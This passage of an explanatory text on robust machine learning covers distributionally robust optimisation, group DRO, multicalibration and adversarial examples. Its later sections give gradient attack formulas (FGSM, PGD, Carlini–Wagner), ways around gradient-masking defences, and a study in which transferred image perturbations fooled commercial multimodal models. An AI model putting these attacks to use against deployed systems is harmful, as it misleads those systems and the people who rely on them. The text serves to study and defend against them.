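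Moment sets are easy to describe, but they do not shrink to the true distribution as more data are collected, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Their worst cases can also look implausible. For example, the worst-case demand distribution in Scarf's problem has only two possible values, as *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024) points out.

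An f-divergence set contains reweighted versions of the data. The divergence of $P$ from the empirical distribution $\hat P$ is the average of $f(s)$ under $\hat P$, where $s$ is an observation's new weight divided by its old one and $f$ is a convex function that is zero at $s = 1$. Choosing $f(s) = (s-1)^2$ gives the χ² divergence, and $f(s) = s \log s$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With either choice, an outcome that is absent from the data keeps probability zero, so if the heaviest recorded load is 105 kg, every distribution in the set gives a load of 106 kg probability zero.

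A Wasserstein set includes distributions formed by shifting the observed data. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure*, describe the Wasserstein distance as the lowest cost of turning one pile of mass into another, when moving a unit from $x$ to $y$ costs $c(x,y)$. If $c(x,y)$ is the distance between $x$ and $y$, adding 0.1 kg to every recorded load gives a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the original. The χ² divergence between the two distributions is infinite if none of the new loads matches an old one.

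### What an average error rate allows

Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer in 1% of cases, or 100 times in 10,000. A subgroup of 500 cases, 5% of the population, could contain all 100 errors. The tool would then be wrong on 20% of that subgroup and right on every other case. A subgroup of 100 cases, 1% of the population, could consist entirely of errors. In general, if the overall error rate is $p$, the error rate in a subgroup that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population can be as high as $\min(1, p/\alpha)$.

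In DRO terms, the adversary may multiply the weight of any case by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the weights still sum to one. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the adversary multiplies the weight of each error by 20, which raises the error rate from 1% to 20%. The worst expected loss over this set is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025), in *Tractable Reformulations of DRO Problems over Structured Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, give an equivalent minimisation, which up to a change of sign in $\tau$ is

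$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\tau}\ \Big\{\tau + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \tau, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the expression at $\alpha = 5\%$ is $\tau + 0.2(1-\tau)$, which has its minimum of 0.2 at $\tau = 0$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, it is $\tau + (1-\tau) = 1$ for every $\tau$ in that range.

The variable $\tau$ comes from the constraint that the weights sum to one. For an f-divergence ball of radius $r$, the dual has a second variable $\lambda$, the multiplier on the constraint that the divergence is at most $r$. The dual problem is to minimise $\tau + \lambda r + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f^*((\ell-\tau)/\lambda)]$ over $\tau$ and $\lambda$, where $f^*(t)$ is the largest value of $st - f(s)$ over $s \ge 0$.

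The worst-case error rate depends heavily on the choice of divergence. Putting all the weight on a 5% subgroup gives a χ² divergence of 19. But a χ² ball of radius 19 also contains reweightings that raise the tool's error rate to 44%, because the ball limits the average squared change in weight, not the largest change. Even a radius of 0.01 lets the error rate double, to about 2%.

All these figures are upper limits that follow from the 1% average error rate alone. The 100 errors may have nothing in common except being errors, in which case no recognisable subgroup has a high error rate.

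### The Wasserstein dual

The worst case over a Wasserstein ball is a search over infinitely many distributions. Duality reduces it to a minimisation over one number, as long as the inner maximum below can be computed:

$$\sup_{W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sup_{z}\big[\ell(z) - \lambda\, c(z, z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

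The radius $\rho$ limits how far, on average, the adversary can move the data. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of movement. For each observation $z_i$, the inner supremum finds the position $z$ with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty for moving there. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the farther observations can move. The term $\lambda\rho$ is the penalty for moving the data by the full average $\rho$.

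Every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound. If the average cost is at most $\rho$, then subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost and adding $\lambda\rho$ cannot lower the expected loss, and the resulting expression at each observation, leaving aside the constant $\lambda\rho$, is at most the inner supremum. The smallest of these bounds is exact because the problem is convex in $P$.

Suppose a lift fails at 106 kg or more, and the records show ten loads of 105 kg and ninety of 100 kg, none of which causes a failure. A budget of 0.05 kg per record is 5 kg in total, enough to raise five of the 105 kg loads to 106 kg, so the worst-case failure probability is 5%. In the dual, let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and set $\lambda = 1$ per kilogram. Raising a load to 106 kg increases the loss by 1, but the penalty is 1 for a 105 kg load and 6 for a 100 kg load, so every inner supremum is 0. The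 dual bound is therefore $\lambda\rho = 0.05$, which equals the worst-case probability.

To choose the decision $x$ as well, the solver replaces each inner supremum with a variable $s_i$ and requires $\ell(x,z) - \lambda c(z,z_i) \le s_i$ for every $z$. This is an ordinary robust constraint, so the methods of the previous section apply.

### Choosing the radius

If the ball contains the true distribution, the true expected loss of every decision is at most its worst-case expected loss over the ball. When the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 95% over the random draw of the data, this bound holds with at least the same probability. It holds for all decisions at once, so it also covers the one the optimiser picks after seeing the data.

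*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) restates the standard formula for a sufficient radius, which Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn introduced in 2018. For large enough samples, it is

$$\rho_N = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2 N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)},$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted probability of missing the true distribution and $d$ is the number of uncertain quantities. The formula assumes independent data and exponentially rare extreme values, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how rare these are. With ten crates, halving the radius takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many records. Kuhn and colleagues report that this rate is essentially the best possible for a ball that must contain the true distribution.

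The constants are a practical obstacle. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that they may be unknown and that the radius they give can be far too cautious, but that a radius chosen by rule of thumb loses the coverage guarantee. A common compromise is cross-validation, which tries several radii on held-out parts of the data and keeps the one that performs best. The experiments in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) compare that radius with two others. One minimises the loss on test data. The other is the only one of the three chosen for the reliability of its bound, and is the smallest radius whose worst-case value covers the test loss in at least 95% of trials.

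High dimension is less of a problem when the guarantee needs to cover only one kind of model. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a radius of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ is enough for linear models. A linear model depends on the data only through a weighted sum, so the relevant distribution is one-dimensional. Rui Gao obtained dimension-free guarantees for a wider class of models in 2023. Chaouach and colleagues object that these results do not help an engineer who solves many different problems with the same data, as in predictive control, and therefore needs a set that contains the true distribution. When the uncertainty has independent components, they give each component its own transport budget, and the resulting sets shrink much faster.

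Assuming independence also rules out some worst cases. In an example from Kharitenko and colleagues, two independent measurements come from the same distribution, all past data are zero, and the adversary may move each measurement by an average squared distance of $\rho$. The largest possible expectation of half their squared difference is then $\rho$. An ordinary Wasserstein ball around the pair also contains distributions in which one measurement is always the negative of the other, which raises the maximum to $2\rho$. The smaller set, which requires independence, is not convex, so the exact worst case is generally hard to compute, and the researchers use a sequence of convex upper bounds instead.

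Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set separate budgets for different regions of the data, so that the adversary cannot use the whole budget in one region. In their simulations this could give better decisions than a Wasserstein ball, but they leave a finite-sample guarantee to later work. Tsang and Shehadeh reduce caution more directly, by minimising $(1-\theta)$ times the average loss on the data plus $\theta$ times the worst-case loss. This is also a DRO problem, whose ambiguity set consists of mixtures of the empirical distribution with each distribution in the original set.

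In some settings, the performance lost by designing for the worst case can be quantified precisely. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) compares a robust controller with one designed for the true distribution of disturbances. When the set of distributions the robust controller guards against has a small radius $\rho$, its extra cost grows at most in proportion to $\rho$. But the number of samples needed to justify that radius grows roughly like $\rho^{-d}$ as $\rho$ shrinks.

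Most of these results let the radius shrink to zero as data accumulate, which is appropriate when sampling error is the only problem. If the future population differs from the past one, the radius has to stay large enough to cover the difference, and past data alone are not enough to determine the size of that difference.

### When robustness equals regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of a model's coefficients to the training loss, so that the model does not fit noise. Several standard penalties turn out to be worst cases in disguise. Least-squares regression chooses coefficients $x$ to minimise $\lVert Ax - b\rVert_2$, where each row of $A$ holds one observation's inputs and $b$ holds the outputs. In 1997 Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret let an adversary add to $A$ any matrix $\Delta$ whose entries, taken as one long list, have a straight-line length of at most $\rho$.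 The result is

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_F\le\rho}\lVert (A+\Delta)x - b\rVert_2 = \lVert Ax-b\rVert_2 + \rho\lVert x\rVert_2 .$$

The triangle inequality shows that the left side cannot exceed the right, and the adversary reaches this bound by pushing the predictions further in the direction of their existing errors. For coefficients $(3, -4)$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5. If the adversary can also alter $b$ within the same total budget, the penalty becomes $\rho\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert_2^2+1}$. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of $x$, gives the same family of solutions as the displayed formula when the penalty strength varies.

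Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor derived the penalty used in the Lasso, a method known for setting many coefficients to exactly zero. Their adversary may change each column of $A$, which holds one input variable, by a vector of length up to $\rho$. In the worst case, every change increases the error along its existing direction, so the effects add up to a penalty of $\rho\lVert x\rVert_1$, or 0.7 in the example. This suggests that the Lasso drops variables because including one is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than the adversary could add by corrupting it.

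The same three researchers analysed support vector machines, which classify by the sign of a linear score $w^\top x + b$. With labels $y = \pm 1$, these machines minimise the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y(w^\top x + b))$, plus a penalty on $w$. If the adversary may move the training points by a total distance of $c$, and no linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, the worst total hinge loss equals the ordinary total plus $c\lVert w\rVert_*$, by the dual-norm identity. Because the limit applies to the total distance, the adversary can use all of it on a few points.

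A Wasserstein ball also shares its budget, and it leads to the same kind of penalty. If the cost of movement is distance, Kuhn and colleagues show that

$$\sup_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(Z)] + \rho\,\mathrm{lip}(\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{lip}(\ell)$ is the steepest rate at which the loss changes. The two sides are equal if the loss is convex and the data can take any value. For the hinge loss with fixed labels, the steepest rate is $\lVert w\rVert_*$, so the support vector machine's penalty returns. A penalty strength can therefore be read as a radius, with the finite-sample guarantee that goes with it.

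The penalty depends on the set of distributions. Over a χ² ball of radius $r$, the worst expected loss is at most the average loss plus $\sqrt{r}$ times the loss's standard deviation, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For bounded losses and small $r$, this bound is accurate to leading order. The worst case is often easier to minimise than a variance-penalised loss, because it is convex whenever the loss is convex, while the variance-penalised loss may not be. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) shows that for a quadratic cost $x^\top Q x$ with an uncertain matrix $Q$, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\theta$ adds exactly $\theta\lVert x\rVert_2^2$, the ridge penalty.

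### A certificate for neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its inputs, so the inner supremum of the Wasserstein dual is usually too hard to compute. In 2017 Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi avoided this problem by fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ instead of the radius $\rho$. They used squared distance as the transport cost and assumed that the slope of the loss changes at a limited rate. If $\lambda$ is large enough, subtracting the penalty $\lambda\lVert z - z_i\rVert_2^2$ adds more downward curvature than the loss has upward curvature. The bracketed expression in the dual then has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find.

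They trained the network to minimise the average height of these peaks, $\frac1N\sum_i \sup_z[\ell(z)-\lambda\lVert z-z_i\rVert_2^2]$. The certificate uses the same average. With high probability, and for every budget $\rho$ at once, the expected loss under any distribution within $\rho$ of the true one is at most the sum of $\lambda\rho$, this average and a sampling-error term that shrinks as the data grow. If $\lambda = 2$, the average is 0.30 and the sampling term is negligible, the bound is 0.40 for $\rho = 0.05$ and 0.50 for $\rho = 0.10$.

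The certificate is a proof with several limits. The method needs a large $\lambda$, which corresponds to a small budget, so it suits only small shifts. It also needs smooth networks, which excludes the common ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. For deep networks the required $\lambda$ is hard to compute, and with a smaller one gradient ascent can stop at a peak that is not the highest, which invalidates the bound. Finally, the certificate limits the average loss but does not guarantee that a particular input keeps its label.

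### Named subgroups

A reweighting adversary can pick out exactly the cases a model gets wrong, and training against every such choice can make the model needlessly cautious. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) restricts the adversary to changing the proportions of groups defined in advance. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest average loss among the groups.

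They tested it on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label. Waterbirds consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in the smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, the second sentence contains such a word and still follows from the first.

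The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard regularisation | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard regularisation | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong ℓ2 penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Average loss, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
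| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as a general failure, although their figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds. The failure occurs because a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the objective, which is the largest group loss, barely distinguishes one such network from another. The errors appear only on new examples, because a network can memorise 56 images without learning what they have in common.

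A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. Training on the average loss then lowers accuracy on the small groups, which is why those rows get worse. Group DRO protects the small groups. On CelebA, neither group DRO nor regularisation was enough alone. Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

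A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling keeps the groups' weights fixed, so they cannot adjust when one group is harder to learn than another. Group DRO updates the weights during training, multiplying each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. For convex losses, the robust solution also minimises the weighted average loss for some set of fixed weights, but Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example where no such weights exist.

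These accuracies are test results, not proofs. The method needs a group label for every training example. It protects only against mixtures of the named groups, so a network trained on Waterbirds has no guarantee for birds photographed in a desert.

### Guarantees over a family of subgroups

Group DRO works with a short list of groups that do not overlap, but a person belongs to many groups at once, by age, sex, region and their combinations. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed guarantees for large families of overlapping subgroups. Let $p(x)$ be the predicted probability of an outcome $y$, which is 0 or 1, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the family. A predictor is multi-accurate if its average error is close to zero in every subgroup:

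$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - p(x) \mid x \in S\,]\,\big| \le \alpha \quad\text{for all } S \in \mathcal{C}.$$

It is multi-calibrated if the same holds among the members of each subgroup who receive the same prediction $v$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - p(x) \mid x \in S,\ p(x) = v\,]\,\big| \le \alpha \quad\text{for all } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and all } v.$$

In practice, the definition rounds predictions to a grid and leaves out slices with too few members to measure.

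Suppose a predictor gives half of a subgroup a probability of 20% and the other half 80%, and the outcome occurs for 50% of each half. The average prediction is 50%, which matches the subgroup's actual rate, so the predictor meets the multi-accuracy condition for this subgroup. It fails the multi-calibration condition because the outcome occurs for 50% of the people who were given 20%.

A simple procedure achieves both properties. It searches for a slice of the population where the average error is too large, shifts the predictions there by that error, and repeats. If the slice makes up a share $s$ of the population and its average error is $g$, the shift lowers the mean squared error by $sg^2$. With slices of at least 1% and errors of at least 0.1, each step lowers it by at least 0.0001. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the procedure stops within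 10,000 steps. The hard part is finding a bad slice in a rich family, which is itself a learning problem. The procedure also needs enough data to distinguish real errors from chance.

A predictor can be multi-calibrated without being accurate about individuals. If an outcome has the same frequency in every subgroup, a predictor that predicts that frequency for everyone is perfectly multi-calibrated, even though it does not distinguish between individuals.

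Restricting such guarantees to a family also makes them attainable. The 100 errors in the earlier example form a subgroup on which the tool is always wrong, so only a perfect tool could pass a test of every possible subgroup. Limiting the test to subgroups that people can describe before seeing the errors avoids this problem, as does limiting the distribution family in court testing to populations relevant to the case.

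## How small input changes make models fail

The digit reader in the first section, which misread every image after tiny changes, was one of several networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for a new image $x'$ that minimises

$$c\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + L(\theta, x', l),$$

with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, and the second becomes small when the model answers $l$. A general-purpose optimiser solved this for one value of $c$ after another, until they had the smallest change that still produced $l$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the changes were too small for people to see. Goodfellow and colleagues list two more findings from that work, which any explanation has to account for. Networks with different designs, or with different training images, often misread the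 same altered image. Shallow models failed as well, so depth alone could not be the cause.

### Three gradient attacks

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For each input value, the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss, and the attack moves the value in that direction by the full $\epsilon$. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no other change in the ℓ∞ ball could raise it more, by the dual-norm identity. The attacker needs to know the model's parameters to compute the gradient, but computes it only once.

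The gradient changes as the image moves, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes it each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. PGD needs the same knowledge of the model as the one-step attack but more computing time. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, accuracy fell from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

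PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and an attacker can restart it from others. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many peaks, far apart but nearly equal in height. The researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out an isolated higher peak.

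Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to looking for the smallest change, with a better objective. Their attack chooses a target label $t$ and minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$. Take the image of a 7 from the first section, with scores of 4.1 for "7" and 3.2 for "1", and let the target be "1". The inner difference starts at 0.9 and reaches zero when "1" draws level. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack gains nothing by pushing further, so it spends the remaining effort on shrinking $\delta$. With $\kappa = 5$ it keeps pushing until "1" leads by 5, which gives a larger change and a more confident mistake. A binary search finds a small $c$ that still works. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each as $(\tanh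 w + 1)/2$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over $w$.

The attacker must know the scores and their gradients, and Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the network. They compared seven versions of the second term. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst, and the best version needed changes about a third as large. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the attack made the network assign every photograph tested to a randomly chosen wrong class, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.96. Spread evenly across the 268,203 numbers in a photograph, that change would move each number by about half of one brightness step.

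The original results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model and data | Attack | Change allowed or needed, per value | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier, digits | one step | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network, digits | one step | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | one step | 0.1, on rescaled pixels | 87.15% |
| Convolutional network, digits | one step | 0.3 | 93.6% |
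| Inception v3, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, random target | 0.006 on average | 100% |

The first three rows come from Goodfellow and colleagues, the fourth from Mądry and colleagues, and the last from Carlini and Wagner, using the ℓ∞ version of their attack. Attacks on the digits need large changes because the pixels are nearly all black or white. A person can still read the digits after a change of 0.25.

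More recent models have the same weakness. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and so can classify a photograph by comparing it with class names. A gradient attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0%.

### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how changes this small can matter. Its margin changes by the weighted sum $w^\top\delta$. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. Suppose each has a weight of size 0.1, and the attacker moves every value by one brightness step, $1/255$. Each move shifts the margin by only 0.0004, but the attacker chooses the directions so that every shift lowers it. Together they lower the margin by 1.2, which is enough to wipe out the 7's margin of 0.9.

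Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because upward and downward shifts mostly cancel. The typical total is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}/255$, or about 0.02, which is 55 times smaller than the worst case. In general, with $n$ values and an average weight of size $m$, the worst-case effect grows like $\epsilon m n$, while the typical effect of noise grows like $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell images of 3s from 7s, then attacked it in one step by changing each pixel by 0.25. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

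### Why trained networks have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Earlier accounts had blamed extreme nonlinearity and pictured the examples as tiny pockets scattered through the space of images. Designers build networks from nearly linear units because they are easy to train, but this also makes them vulnerable to a linear attack that takes little computation. When the researchers moved an image steadily in the attack's direction, the class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the network gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. They also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a maxout network.

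*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. A network of ReLU units is made of linear pieces, and the boundaries between pieces can be computed exactly along any straight line through the input space. The line from an image to its adversarial example crossed many pieces, and lines in the one-step attack's directions crossed more than lines in random directions did. These results refute the assumption that the network is one linear function throughout the neighbourhood, but they are compatible with a looser version in which a score rises steadily across many pieces. Carlini and Wagner found similar behaviour in their own networks, where the target's score rose almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

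Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin raised a different objection in 2016, that high dimension alone need not make a linear model fragile. Adding pixels increases the effect of the attack, but it can also increase the ordinary score $w^\top x$ at the same rate.

A second family of explanations starts from geometry. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface. Two random points are typically 1.41 apart, but at least half of all points lie within about 0.10 of an error, however the errors are arranged. If the classifier is wrong on one point in a billion, that distance is still only about 0.27. Justin Gilmer and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on millions of fresh random points, yet a gradient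 search found misclassified points close to typical correct ones.

The calculation applies to data spread evenly over a sphere, but photographs are not spread that way. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that such theories often fail to capture what happens in practice. They attribute the failures to patterns in the training data that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change. They call any number computed from an image a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, even if it is not robust or people cannot see it.

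Their main experiment asks whether fragile features are enough to learn from:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network calls it a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

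Nearly all of the new labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly when the researchers chose the new classes at random. A network trained on the original data reached 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the researchers relabelled every image in a class as the same other class, so that all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. The visible content then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

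The harder version, with fixed relabelling, is stronger evidence because anything the network learned from the visible content would lower its test score. With random labels, an alteration might add a faint trace of visible cat features, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can get a little accuracy from such traces.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It was substantially more robust than one trained on the original images. Both sets of images had the same number of pixels, so input dimension cannot fully explain why small changes make models fail. Fragile features do not fully explain it either, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use them and from which a new network learns nothing. The linear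 and feature accounts are compatible, because a sum of thousands of weak pixel correlations is nearly linear, predicts the label, and is easy for an attacker to reverse.

### Transfer to other models and to physical objects

Under both accounts, an image altered to fool one model should often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. In their tests on altered digits, a maxout network and a linear classifier gave the same wrong answer for 84.6% of the digits that both misread. For the maxout network and the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%.

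Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile features that different networks share. They altered images against one network, ResNet-50, applied the fixed relabelling, and trained five network designs on the result. The designs that learned most from those images were also, when trained normally, the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

Transfer matters because an attacker may have no access to a model's parameters. An attack with full access is called white-box, and one that can only send inputs and see outputs is called black-box. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) divides black-box attacks into those that use the model's scores, those that use only its final answers, and those that are developed on a substitute model in the hope that they transfer to the target.

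The last approach works on commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* ran plain PGD on several public CLIP models at once, altering one picture so that the models processed it as another. It then gave the altered pictures to six commercial models that accept images, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across hundreds of trials, some of which tried to make a model mistake one person for another. The researchers knew nothing about the commercial models' parameters and deliberately used a technique about ten years old. An attacker who tested several versions of a picture first could expect to succeed more often, so the figures are a lower bound on the risk.

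A physical object is a harder target because the camera's angle, distance and lighting all change the pixels. The solution is to optimise the average result over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\big],$$

where $t$ is a random rotation, rescaling or change of light. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues used it to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle, which an ImageNet network then labelled a rifle in 82% of photographs from varied angles. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier read it as a speed limit in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. That classifier was a small research network that received cropped pictures of the sign, so the result does not show that a complete driving system would have failed.

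### Why a failed attack proves little

Defensive distillation, proposed in 2015, seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method trains a network with its scores divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division when the network is in use, which makes the scores about 100 times larger than usual. The probability of the leading class then rounds to 1, and the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10 it needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.60, against 0.33 without the defence, so distillation helped a little, but far less than it had seemed to.

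*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can hide its gradients and how an attacker can get around each. A defence may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker then runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. A defence may also add randomness, so that the gradient differs on every run, and the attacker averages it over many runs. Or a defence may pass the image through a long loop of calculations that makes the gradient vanish or explode, in which case the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that bypass the loop.

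With these remedies, the attacks cut the accuracy of six of the seven affected defences to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh's to 55%. The attacks stayed within the perturbation limits set in each defence's own paper.

The same paper lists five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
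- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

The third check works because an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can recover the right label from a grey picture. All five checks test the attack, and passing them does not prove that a defence is sound, although researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs.

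By 2020 researchers tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence, whereas in 2017 they almost never did. Such attacks can still fall short, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by breaking thirteen defences. Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others maximised a loss that poorly predicted whether the attack would succeed, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed adversarial examples. One defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, which made the model's predictions jump after tiny input changes and left its gradients useless for guiding an attack. An attack that only queries the model's scores can do better in such cases. Against defences that try to detect altered images, Tramèr and colleagues often picked an ordinary image from another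 class and changed the input until the network's internal activity matched that image's, which made the change hard to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the thirteen defences using only known techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. All but one group of inventors acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. They also do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless.

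### Standard attacks and tailored ones

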